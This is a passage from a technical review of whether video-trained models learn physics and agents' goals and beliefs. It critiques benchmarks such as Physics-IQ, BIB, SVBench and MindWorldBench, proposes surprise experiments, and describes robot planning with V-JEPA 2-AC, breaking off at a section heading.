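*World Models Need a Physical Registry* tests a compromise, in which designers build in a place for predictions but not the predictions themselves. It adds eight slots to a generator, one for each of eight moments in the clip. A frozen latent predictor fills the slots with its forecast, and training pushes them towards a summary of what really happened. The slots then exchange information with the rest of the network as it removes noise. These are average scores on the corrected version of Physics-IQ:

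| Training | From one image | From video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.3 | 46.4 |
| Same kind of target, but no slots | 41.8 | 46.9 |
| Slots, but no target | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| Slots and target | 51.2 | 55.1 |

This is good evidence that a separate state helps a generator use a forecast. It is weaker evidence of general physical knowledge, because all four versions were trained on the central camera's videos of the 66 Physics-IQ experiments and tested on videos of the same experiments from the left and right cameras. The slots also represent moments rather than objects, so the result supports giving a model an explicit state but not building in objects.

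### Can extra training on physics close the gap?

In a second experiment with the registry, the researchers fine-tuned generators on a mixture of physics, web, simulation and robot videos that excluded Physics-IQ. When generating from one image, the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Nano raised its score from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above the 42.7 of a Cosmos model four times its size. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos barely changed the score of a smaller Wan model, which suggests that more physics footage does little by itself. But the registry added only 1.5 points on that model, about as much as the score varies between runs.

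Part of the gain might come from a model's videos being more alike, which raises Physics-IQ scores. Every attempt at a scene starts from the same forecast, which could reduce the differences between attempts. Greater similarity would not explain why the registry also improved physical adherence on WorldModelBench for all four generators tested, since that benchmark does not compare each video with a single recording.

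Training on simulated videos can improve particular skills. *Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) describes KineMask, which lets a user set an object's initial velocity. After training on simulated rigid objects, it produced more realistic collisions than general-purpose generators such as CogVideoX. But this approach has limits. Kang and colleagues trained their models only on videos with correct physics, and the models still failed outside the training range.

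### Measuring the scene and calling a simulator

The remaining proposal, from Luo and colleagues, is that an agent should work out the outcome and the video model should only draw it. The best evidence for this is that Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on FlipTest when it wrote a program to measure each picture. *World Models* similarly suggests combining the realistic images of diffusion models with the physical guarantees of simulation engines.

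Careful measurement can help with a problem that more training may not solve. Kang and colleagues describe scenes in which a ball is a pixel wider or narrower than a gap. Their generator produced a plausible but wrong outcome because the difference was barely visible. Measurement can help when the picture contains the information needed to predict the outcome, as in FlipTest. It helps less when the outcome depends on something a still image doesn't show, such as an object's weight or the friction under it. The agent would then have to infer that property from earlier motion, or from what it knows about materials, before a simulator could help.

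## Do video-trained networks expect agents to pursue goals?

Most of the evidence about objects comes from large models trained on natural video. For goals, researchers have mainly tested much smaller networks trained on cartoons of moving shapes.

The cartoons come from the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), which adapts infant experiments, including Woodward's toy swap and the barrier experiment, so that infants and machines can take the same test. The videos show a grid from above. The agent is a plain moving shape without eyes or limbs, and other shapes serve as objects, walls and tools.

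Each item begins with eight familiarisation trials in which the agent behaves consistently. A test trial then ends in an expected or an unexpected way, and a network passes if its prediction error is higher for the unexpected ending. The items cover five expectations:

- An agent that has always gone to one of two objects should go to it again after the objects change places.
- A new agent need not share the first agent's preference.
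- If walls enclose the preferred object, the agent may go to the other one.
- An agent that has gone round a wall to reach an object should take the short path once the wall is gone. An agent that took detours for no reason creates no such expectation.
- An agent that has used a key to remove a barrier should ignore the key when the barrier isn't in its way.

Suppose a preference item uses a blue square and a red triangle. In all eight familiarisation trials, the agent starts from the same spot and moves to the square, which is always somewhere on the left. The test uses the two locations from one of those trials but swaps the objects. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to the square, now on the right. In the unexpected ending, it takes the old path to the triangle. A network that predicts the agent will repeat its old movement will fail almost every item, and one that ignores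 the earlier trials will pass about half.

The benchmark also supplies 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings. In one set, an agent travels across the grid to a single object. In another, an agent keeps choosing the same one of two objects, but both are right beside it. To pass the preference items, a network has to combine what it learned separately from these two sets.

### Infants and networks on the same videos

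Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed BIB videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In their preregistered main experiment, they collected 288 sessions from 58 infants, with 47 to 49 sessions per task. They also ran three small neural networks on the same videos. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame. The surprise score was the largest prediction error on any single frame.

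| Task | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Looked longer when the agent chose the other object (p = 0.049) | One had lower error when the agent went to the old location; two showed no difference |
| New agent | No reliable difference (p = 0.07) | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | No difference (p = 0.89) | The frame predictor had higher error when the agent passed up an accessible preferred object |
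| Efficient agent | Looked longer at a needless detour (p = 0.008) | Higher error on the detour, by a wider margin than in infants |
| Inefficient agent | No reliable difference (p = 0.12) | No expectation of efficiency |
| Key and barrier | No difference (p = 0.85) | Higher error on a needless trip to the key, but only if the barrier was gone |

Infants and the networks differed most clearly on preference. Infants seem to have linked the agent with an object, while none of the networks did. One of the move predictors passed only 26 per cent of the preference items in the full benchmark, because it had linked the agent with a place. The other two passed about 48 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues found that these two mostly predicted that the agent would move to the closer object, although their training included 10,000 episodes in which agents chose consistently.

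The frame predictor's result on inaccessible goals has a simple explanation that doesn't involve preferences. If the model had learned only that agents move to objects and that walls block them, its error would be lower when one object was walled in, because that leaves one possible destination instead of two.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants'. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while a model with zero surprise on every task would have been closer, at 0.14. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because individual infants' looking times vary a lot, which makes the average differences between endings small on the scale used. A network that passed every item by a wide margin would therefore also be far from the infants' pattern.

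The infants are also a less reliable standard of comparison than the benchmark's name suggests. They passed only two of the six tasks. Those two results are fairly credible because a smaller first experiment had found both, but the preference result only just reached significance. Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for the four failures, including that infants may not have understood what the key did and that the new agent may have held their attention just by being new.

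Stojnić and colleagues' conclusion about inefficient agents also goes further than their data. They say infants expect efficiency even from an agent that used to take pointless detours, but the infants did not look reliably longer when such an agent took another detour. The conclusion is based on the infants' response not differing reliably from their response to an efficient agent (p = 0.48), and a study of this size could easily miss a difference. For the networks, Gandhi and colleagues reported an expectation of efficiency from every agent, whereas Stojnić and colleagues found no such expectation for agents that had been inefficient. However, Gandhi and colleagues compared an efficient agent's detour with an inefficient agent's detour, while Stojnić and colleagues compared a detour with a direct path.

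### A network that came closer

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, trained a different kind of network on the same episodes. Theirs was a transformer, which relies on attention, and this might help it relate an agent to an object. To save memory, it looked only at the three patches that changed most from one frame to the next. It predicted both the agent's next position and the next frame. These are the shares of item pairs that each network got right, in per cent:

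| Task | Move predictor, frames unordered | Move predictor, frames in order | Frame predictor | Video transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 |
| New agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 89.8 |
| Efficient agent | 96.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 29.5 |
| Key and barrier | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 92.6 |

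The preference score matters most because a network can't reach 82 per cent by repeating the old path or picking the nearer object. So by predicting video, a network can learn that a particular agent returns to a particular object, at least when its training includes thousands of agents that do.

Hein and Diepold then tested which information the transformer relied on. It did almost as well on the preference task with one familiarisation trial as with eight. When they removed patches from that one trial one at a time, the most influential patch in 53 per cent of cases came from the last two frames, when the agent was arriving at the object. The network may therefore have learned the simple rule that an agent goes to the object it touched last time. Csibra raised a similar worry about the infants in Woodward's experiment.

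The network's score of 93 per cent on the key-and-barrier task is less impressive than it looks. In 47 per cent of cases, it at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, though the key was usually far away. In the training videos, the first step does land there because the key is always next to the agent. The network also often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of the episode, even if no agent had used the key. In training the barrier has always gone by then, so the network had learned when barriers disappear without learning what makes them disappear.

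The low score for inefficient agents probably has a similarly simple cause. The network had never seen an inefficient agent in training, so its error was slightly higher whenever one appeared. Hein and Diepold count this result as closer to the infants' behavior, but the infants' result on that task was inconclusive.

### Building goals and planning in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a program with the built-in assumption that agents have preferences, choose goals and plan how to reach them. It passed between 96 and 99.7 per cent of item pairs, depending on the task.

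The program is a form of inverse planning. It keeps an estimate of each agent's preferences and updates it after every trial. In a simple version with two objects, the probability that the agent chooses the square next is

P(square) = (n + α) / (N + 2α)

N is the number of earlier trials, n is the number in which the agent chose the square, and α sets how much weight the program initially gives to the agent having no preference. With α = 1, if the agent chose the square in all eight earlier trials, the probability that it will choose the square again is 9/10. A move to the triangle then has a surprise of 2.3 nats, and a move to the square 0.1. For a new agent, N is 0, so both probabilities are one half and either move has a surprise of 0.7. If walls enclose the square, the program drops it from the list and rescales the rest, so the triangle has a probability of 1 and choosing it has a surprise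 of 0. The same calculation handles three of the benchmark's tasks.

The program models efficiency with the softmax rule, but it estimates each agent's reliability, β, from the agent's behaviour instead of assuming a value. After an agent takes eight pointless detours, the estimate of β is low, so another detour is not very surprising.

As with ADEPT in physics, the result is evidence that these concepts are enough to pass the test, but not that a network would learn them from video. The program was given a list of where everything was rather than pixels, and its designers used separate synthetic episodes to tune how it converts surprise into plausibility.

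AGENT, a benchmark that Tianmin Shu and colleagues published in 2021, tests some of the same expectations as BIB, using three-dimensional scenes and ratings from adults. Gandhi and colleagues note that AGENT's training and test videos differ less from each other than BIB's do, which makes it easier for a network to succeed without learning anything general. *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference, Knowledge, and Perceptual Access* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of this. It extends AGENT to scenes where barriers block an agent's view.

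Suppose an agent picks the only object it can see, then picks a different one when both are in view. The first choice is weak evidence of its preference, because the agent may not have known there was an alternative. Adults rated the second choice as less surprising in such cases than when the agent had seen both objects from the start. They were fully surprised again if the agent had seen the hidden object before barriers blocked its view. An inverse-planning model that tracked what the agent saw and knew matched this pattern, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.85. A neural network that had succeeded on the original AGENT reached only 0.38, even after training on 360 of the new trials, and ranked 10 of the 24 pairs in the wrong order.

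Inferring an agent's goal also depends on physics, since what the agent can do limits what its actions reveal. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) animated pairs of shapes that push objects around and help or hinder each other. People picked the right goal from a long list 78 per cent of the time. A planner combined with a physics engine did about as well in three of four kinds of scene. In the fourth, where two agents wanted to move the same object to different places, it scored 59 per cent and people scored 76.

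Without the physics engine, the planner identified only 35 per cent of goals in scenes where the agents acted independently. A network trained on the animations did badly and often mistook a tug-of-war for cooperation, presumably because two agents pulling on an object move together much as two agents carrying it do. Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified goals much less accurately than people did, though stronger vision-language models have since appeared.

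### Are kitchen predictions about goals?

These results are weak evidence about models trained on natural video. Hein and Diepold's network has about 770,000 parameters, while the largest V-JEPA 2 has about a billion. The smaller network's failures may come from its size or its narrow training. Its successes aren't evidence that a model would learn the same things from natural video, because the benchmark's training videos were designed to show agents with stable preferences, whereas people in natural video change their minds, get distracted and do several things at once.

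The closest evidence from large models comes from predicting people's next actions in cooking videos. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 contains 100 hours of first-person video from 45 kitchens, and the task is to name an action one second before it begins. Assran and colleagues left V-JEPA 2 unchanged and trained a probe on labelled examples to predict the next action from the model's activity as it processed four seconds of video. The probe's top five predictions included the right verb and noun 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over kinds of action so that common ones didn't dominate. The best earlier system, which used a large language model, scored 27.6 per cent.

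A model could predict people's actions in a kitchen well without understanding their goals. *Action-Guided Attention for Video Action Anticipation* (2026) describes a model that predicted someone would put a plate down rather than pick one up, and attributes the prediction to the model inferring the person's intention from earlier frames. But someone who has just picked up a plate nearly always puts it down somewhere, so a model could learn to predict this from the order in which actions usually occur, without inferring the person's intention.

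There are several reasons to suspect that routine explains most of the success:

- Much of the answer is already visible. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *JFAA* won this year's challenge with a newer V-JEPA, show a case in which it correctly predicted "take plate". The plate was in view and the hand was moving.
- Assran and colleagues' probe did nearly as well without V-JEPA 2's prediction of the coming frame. They conclude that the task mostly requires understanding the present scene, "as opposed to forecasting capabilities".
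- Accuracy fell sharply as they increased the gap from one second to ten. A goal should help most over longer gaps, when the current movement no longer gives the answer away. However, people can also do many different things in ten seconds, so some decline is unavoidable.
- *Forecasting Human-Object Interaction* (2019) points out that the original EPIC-Kitchens dataset splits one long action into several identical short ones. "More of the same" is therefore often correct.

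*Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), which introduced the dataset, had already reported that its baseline predicted "put" too often, and suggested that avoiding this would take a longer-term understanding of the person's goal. The newer models have at least learned more than the habits of particular cooks. Chu and colleagues' model scored 27.95 on the challenge's hidden test set, and 30.9 on the part of it with people who were not in the training videos.

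A better test would use cases where the goal and the usual routine lead to different predictions. Someone making tea usually fills the kettle and then switches it on. If the video has shown that the kettle is already full, a model that follows the routine should still predict that the person will go to the tap, while a model that uses the goal should predict that they will switch the kettle on. The standard kitchen score doesn't separate such cases from the rest.

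### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured surprise in a latent video predictor such as V-JEPA, or in a diffusion model trained on natural video, when an agent abandons its goal. *MindWorldBench* (2026) tests how characters behave in generated videos, which is a related but different question. Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA's prediction error to measure surprise about objects, and researchers could apply the same method to agents with few changes.

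The first change is to shorten the experiment, because BIB episodes can last two minutes and V-JEPA 2 was trained on clips of at most 16 seconds. One reach, a swap and a second reach would fit in that time. A ball sits on the left of a turntable and a toy bear on the right. A hand takes the ball and puts it back. The turntable rotates until the toys have changed places, and the hand reaches again. In half of the videos, the hand takes the bear first.

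| First reach | Then reaches left, to the bear | Then reaches right, to the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to the ball | Old path, new toy | New path, same toy |
| Right, to the bear | New path, same toy | Old path, new toy |

Let S(left | ball) be the model's error on a reach to the left after the hand has taken the ball, and so on. The researchers would calculate

D = [S(left | ball) − S(right | ball)] − [S(left | bear) − S(right | bear)]

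D is positive if the model's predictions follow the toy and negative if they follow the path. If the error depends only on what the second reach looks like, for example because reaching left involves more motion, the terms cancel and D is zero. This test applies the logic of Hristov and colleagues' platform test to a hand.

A positive D could also arise because the model has already seen the hand on the ball, which might make a second picture of it easier to predict. The researchers should therefore stop measuring before the hand touches either toy. Xu and Cai mark the start of a violation as the first frame in which the relevant object differs between the two videos. Error measured from that frame until just before contact, and only in the patches around the hand, would reflect where the hand is going.

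They should then repeat the test with a rod that moves along the same paths at the same speed, as Woodward did. If D is just as large for the rod, the model has learned that moving things return to what they touched before, without distinguishing agents from other objects. Testing untrained networks would show how much of D comes from the test videos themselves. A more demanding comparison would train the same network on natural video without people or animals. If D disappeared, that would suggest the original model had learned the expectation by watching agents.

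The barrier experiment needs a similar control for motion, because a detour is usually longer than a straight path. BIB includes items in which the object starts closer to the agent on the inefficient trip, so that both trips take the same time. The experiment also needs to check whether the model expects walls to be solid, because an agent has a reason to go round a wall only if it can't walk through. V-JEPA has shown little sensitivity to solidity. If its error didn't rise when the agent walked through the wall, a failure on the goal test wouldn't show whether it expects agents to pursue goals.

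For diffusion models, the researchers could put the whole sequence in one video and compare the denoising error on the second reach. This comparison would need the same controls.

A model could pass all of these tests by tracking something that only correlates with a goal. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue that without labels for what people want and believe, nobody can tell a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a correlate in behaviour. They therefore simulated pedestrians whose preferences and beliefs they had set, and trained a network with separate parts to represent each. When they replaced the network's estimate of what a pedestrian wanted, the destination it predicted for that pedestrian shifted to match.

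V-JEPA has no such labelled place for goals, but the researchers could look for one. They know which toy the hand took first, so they could train a probe to read this from the model's activity after the swap. They could then change that activity from "ball" to "bear" and check whether the model predicts a reach towards the bear instead.

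## Do characters in generated videos act on their own goals and beliefs?

Researchers have examined what people do in videos generated by large models, though nobody seems to have published a surprise test of goals for such a model. In one benchmark, the prompt describes a situation from a psychology experiment, and the model has to show how someone responds. In another, the prompt says what a person wants or believes, and the model has to show what that person does.

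### Scenes from psychology experiments

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 30 experiments from developmental and social psychology into prompts for video generators. In one prompt, a woman repeatedly reaches for a pen under a table but can't get to it, while a boy watches nearby. The prompt leaves out what the boy does next, and the expected outcome is that he helps her.

Language models write and check the prompts. They remove phrases that describe a mental state, such as "decides to help", and anything that gives away the outcome. Each scene has easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer cues in the harder ones.

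Most generators produce only short clips, so Peng and colleagues used 15 of the experiments for their main test. Gemini 2.5 Pro watched each video and answered five yes-or-no questions:

- Does the video show the behaviour that the experiment is about?
- Does it contain the people, objects and setting in the prompt?
- Do the characters' actions make causal and social sense?
- Are cues such as gaze and gestures clear?
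- Is the picture stable and believable?

The score is the share of "yes" answers. These are the overall scores and the tasks closest to goals, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Detour | Choosing a tool | Simple helping | Costly helping | Helping based on what the other person can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6 | 68.6 | 85.0 | 62.2 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 85.0 | 48.9 | 75.0 | 53.3 |
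| Hailuo 02 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 48.6 | 45.0 | 55.6 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 31.1 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
| LTX | 27.6 | 17.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 15.0 | 17.8 |

The scores for single tasks are rough. Judging by the percentages, each seems to come from nine videos or fewer. If so, Sora 2 Pro's lead over Veo 3.1 on the detour task is two answers out of 35.

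The overall score also depends on much more than social reasoning, so Sora 2 Pro's 79.6 per cent does not mean that its characters responded correctly four times out of five. If a model draws the woman, the pen and the watching boy as described but the boy never moves, the video could still get a "yes" for following the prompt, for clear cues and for a stable picture. That would give it 60 per cent, more than Hailuo 02's average.

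This mixing affected the results. Sora 2 Pro scored 73.8 per cent on easy prompts and 84.8 per cent on medium ones, and Veo 3.1 also did worst on the easy prompts. Peng and colleagues suggest that a short clip can't show all the cues in an easy prompt, so the models lose marks for following the prompt badly. People who judged a sample of 160 videos were more lenient than Gemini about the prompt, the cues and the picture, but much stricter on the two questions about reasoning. The automatic scores therefore probably overstate how often the characters behave as the experiment requires.

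Some prompts also give away much of the answer, although human judges thought that about 87 per cent of the finished prompts expressed the right idea without giving it away. The supplement to the conference version, *SVBench* (2026), includes an easy prompt in which a woman kneels in front of a crying girl and opens her arms. The expected outcome is that she hugs or comforts the girl. The hard version is a fairer test because the woman is just sitting at the other end of the bench.

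The best generators can often produce a typical social response that the prompt doesn't name. But the easy, medium and hard versions of a scene share the same expected outcome, so a model that makes every bystander help would pass all three. A better test would add a matched scene in which the woman pushes the pen away on purpose. If the boy still fetched it, his help would not depend on what she wanted.

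### The tests left out of the main set

The experiments that test goals and beliefs most directly need longer videos, so they are not among the 15. They include false-belief tests and a test in which someone tries to do something and fails. The supplement reports results on these for three generators of long videos. On the Sally-Anne test, in which one character moves another's toy, LongLive scored 33.3 per cent, Self-Forcing 40.0 per cent and SkyReels-V2 6.7 per cent. All three scored 6.7 per cent on the failed-attempt test.

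These scores come from one scene per test, at three levels of difficulty. That makes 15 answers for each model, so a score of 6.7 per cent is a single "yes".

Such scores reveal little about beliefs, as one of the failed videos shows. In the prompt, a woman puts a toy mouse in a blue shoe box and leaves the room. A girl moves the mouse to a red bag, and the woman comes back for it. In LongLive's video, the woman never leaves and the mouse stays in the shoe box. She has no false belief to act on, so the video can't show whether the model would have made her act on one. According to the abstract of *SVBench*, current models "systematically fail" at belief reasoning, but these few long videos are the benchmark's only direct tests of false belief.

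### One picture, two beliefs

*MindWorldBench* avoids the long set-up by describing the mental state in the prompt. The generator receives a still image and a text that says what a person sees, wants or believes. The text is not supposed to mention what the person does. The benchmark has 744 prompts, two for each of its 372 images, and the two prompts for an image describe different mental states.

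In one pair, two closed boxes stand on a table. The text says that the left box contains a small ball, the right box is empty and a person wants the ball. In the first version, the person believes the ball is in the left box, and in the second, they believe it is in the right box. They should therefore open the left box in the first video and the right box in the second. A model that shows the person opening the same box both times will get only one video right.

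Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the person's action fits the mental state, and these judgements give the intention accuracy. It separately judges whether the facts of the scene stay the same. In the second version, the right-hand box should be empty. If the ball appears there, the video model has changed the facts to match the belief. Gemini's judgement of the action agreed with the majority of ten people 92 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 videos.

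| Model | Plausibility (1 to 5) | Intention accuracy (%) | Facts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 4.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling | 4.2 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.3 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| CogVideoX | 4.0 | 27.7 | 54.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
| LongCat-Video | 4.6 | 22.2 | 65.1 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
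| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

Plausible videos often showed the wrong action or none. LongCat-Video had the highest plausibility score, but its characters took the right action in only 22 per cent of videos. A video of a person standing in front of two boxes and doing nothing is plausible, and it also leaves the facts of the scene unchanged.

Veo 3.1's result is good evidence that the stated mental state affects what its characters do. Suppose a model ignores the mental state and shows the left box being opened with probability q and the right box with probability r. It is then correct with probability q on the first prompt and r on the second, so its average accuracy is

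(q + r) / 2 ≤ 50%

because q and r can't add up to more than 1. Veo 3.1 scored 59.5 per cent. Over 744 prompts, luck is very unlikely to explain that margin, though errors by the judge could account for part of it.

The other ten models scored below 50 per cent, but that doesn't show that the mental state had no effect on their videos. Many of those videos may contain neither of the two actions. For the same reason, LTX 2.3's score of 11.9 per cent doesn't mean that its characters usually act against their beliefs.

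*MindWorldBench* also reports how often each model got both prompts in a pair right, but some of these figures don't fit the accuracies in the table. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs with both prompts right plus half the share with one right, so it can't be lower than the share with both right. The paper reports that Wan 2.6 got both right in 51.1 per cent of pairs but had an accuracy of 39.0 per cent. For LTX 2.3, the paired figures imply an accuracy of about 30 per cent, not the 11.9 per cent in the table.

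The figures for getting both the action and the facts of the scene right have a similar problem. Wan 2.2 reportedly got both right in 34.8 per cent of videos, but got the action right in only 28.7 per cent. These extra analyses may cover only some of the videos. For example, no whole number of pairs out of 372 gives Veo 3.1's paired score of 54.2 per cent, but 26 out of 48 does. The accuracies in the table are safer to rely on because they cover all the prompts.

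### Omniscient bias

*MindWorldBench* describes one kind of failure as omniscient bias, in which a character acts on the facts instead of its own beliefs. In the second version of the box scene, the person believes the ball is in the box on the right but opens the one on the left, where the ball really is. Most 3-year-olds make a similar mistake when they name the toy's real location in a false-belief story.

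The benchmark doesn't report how often this happens. Its breakdown by type of mental state suggests that the bias is not the main cause of Veo 3.1's errors. Veo 3.1 was right on 58.3 per cent of the prompts about beliefs and 61.6 per cent of those about desires. If its characters usually acted on the facts when their beliefs were false, the difference should be larger. The comparison is rough because many of the belief prompts contain no false belief. In one pair of prompts, a person looks for a USB drive in one of three closed boxes, and the text doesn't include the drive's actual location.

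*MindWorldBench* attributes the bias to models not separating what the picture shows from what the character knows. That can't be the whole explanation in the box scene, because the boxes are closed and only the text gives the ball's location. A model that shows the left box being opened may simply be responding to the words "left box" and "ball".

A model could also get both versions right without distinguishing belief from fact, by showing the person opening the last box mentioned in the prompt. Both prompts start with the ball in the left box and end with the box where the person believes it is. Researchers could check for this by stating the belief first and the ball's real location last.

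Researchers could also measure omniscient bias directly by taking the videos for false-belief prompts in which the person opens one of the two boxes, and counting how often that box contains the ball. They would need to swap the boxes in half of the scenes, since a model might favour one side. Until someone does this, omniscient bias is a plausible description of some failures, but its size is unknown.

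### Which part of the system does the reasoning?

When a character acts correctly, the network trained on video may not have inferred that action from the character's goal and beliefs. A text encoder, often a language model, turns the prompt into numbers that guide the video network, and some commercial services first have another language model rewrite the prompt. If the rewriter changes "wants the ball and believes it is in the right box" to "opens the right box", the video network only has to show the stated action.

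This can be misleading, as tests with mathematics problems show. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave Sora 2 written problems and had it generate videos of someone solving them and saying the answer aloud. On a set of school-level word problems, the spoken answer was right 98.9 per cent of the time, but the written answer in the last frame was right only 75.7 per cent of the time. Sora 2 also struggled to show fully correct working. Tong, Mou and colleagues suggest that its ability to reason about text may come from the prompt rewriter.

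Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, built such a rewriter on purpose. It is a small vision-language model that receives the first frame and the user's instruction, reasons in text about what should happen, and writes a more explicit prompt. They trained it by rewarding good text, without generating any videos. Several generators did substantially better on reasoning tasks with this rewriter, although their own design stayed the same.

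The high scores of Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 are therefore evidence about the complete products, not evidence that training on video taught a network how people act on their goals. Differences between prompt rewriters might also explain part of the gap between commercial and openly available models. Running an open model without a rewriter would remove one source of help, but its text encoder may still have learned from text that people look for an object where they believe it is.

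### Could the model have drawn the right action?

Conversely, a system may work out the right action but fail to draw it. FlipTest shows that this happens with physical events, since even the best model it tested sometimes drew the wrong outcome when the prompt stated the right one. Hands opening a particular box are at least as hard to draw as a box falling off a table.

*MindWorldBench* partly allows for this by also calculating accuracy for only the videos that show one of the two relevant actions. This excludes characters who do nothing, but it doesn't explain why they did nothing. Naming the action in the prompt would be a more direct check. If LTX 2.3 opened the correct box in only 15 per cent of videos when told which one to open, its score of 11.9 per cent would be almost no evidence about how it handles beliefs. If it succeeded in 90 per cent, the low score would show that it usually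 fails to infer the action from the character's mental state.

### Acting out a goal and inferring one

Infants in the experiments on goals had to work out what an agent wanted from what it did. The prompts in *MindWorldBench* state what the person wants, so the model only has to generate an action that fits the goal. A model could learn to do this from captioned videos in which people who "want a drink" pick up a glass, and still be unable to infer what someone wants from their movements.

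Some of the benchmark's prompts nearly name the action. In one, a person wants to go through a door and believes it needs to be pulled open. In another, someone wants to wash their hands and believes the proper sequence is to wet them first. A model can get these right by following the last few words as an instruction.

Peng and colleagues come closer to testing inference, because their prompts describe a character's behaviour without stating the goal. But the description "repeatedly reaches for a pen" already identifies the pen as what the woman wants, whereas someone watching her would have to work that out from her movements.

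Researchers have tested inference from behaviour more directly in vision-language models. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 590 examples set in simulated homes. In some of them, a person comes back to a room and searches for something that someone else has moved. The model has to infer the person's goal and false belief, then decide how to help. People did much better than the models, which often relied on what usually happens in a room. In a kitchen, for example, a model might predict that a person was going to clean the dishes when she was looking for a missing item. These results are not direct evidence about video generators. *MindPower* also tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and companies have since released stronger ones.

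The same approach could work for generators that can continue a video. Researchers could stop the turntable videos proposed for the surprise test after the toys change places, then have the model continue them with a prompt that says only that the hand reaches again. If the hand went to whichever toy it had taken first, the model would be using the earlier choice. The prompt would contain no goal for a text encoder to pass on, but researchers would have to switch off any prompt rewriter that could see the video, since it could add one.

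To test understanding of false beliefs, the video could show a person watching a ball go into one of two boxes, then turning away while someone moves it to the other. The model would have to infer which box she should open based on what she saw.

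## What follows for AI that plans or is tested inside a learned video model?

A robot can use a learned model to choose its actions, and a company can use one to test whether its robots or cars are safe. Researchers have built both kinds of system and measured how well some of them work. Others propose making advanced AI safe by having it check its plans against a world model, but these proposals are still mostly arguments and need a more accurate model than anyone has yet trained on video. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible, a different standard from realistic footage or a high score on matched pairs.

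### Choosing an action by predicting its result

V-JEPA 2 has no input for actions, so Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on robot video. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes a summary of the current camera image, the state of the robot's gripper and a possible action. It predicts the summary of the image the camera will record a quarter of a second later. Each action is seven numbers describing how the gripper moves, turns, and opens or closes.

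To set a task, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The robot then plans as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into summaries, z and z_g.
2. The program draws hundreds of possible actions at random.
3. For each action a, the predictor P forecasts the next summary, and the program measures how far this is from the goal.
4. The program keeps the best actions, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats the process several times.
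5. The robot carries out the action that the search settles on, takes a new picture and plans again.

The distance in step 3 is called the energy:

energy(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here s is the gripper's state. The program can also score a sequence of actions, but the robot carries out only the first before it plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to copy human demonstrations without predicting their results. Each figure is the percentage of successes in 20 trials:

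| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

They also planned with a version of the video generator Cosmos in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

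These results show that a model trained mostly on passive video can support simple plans with some help from the researchers. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, so the planner did not have to identify grasping the object as the first step. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

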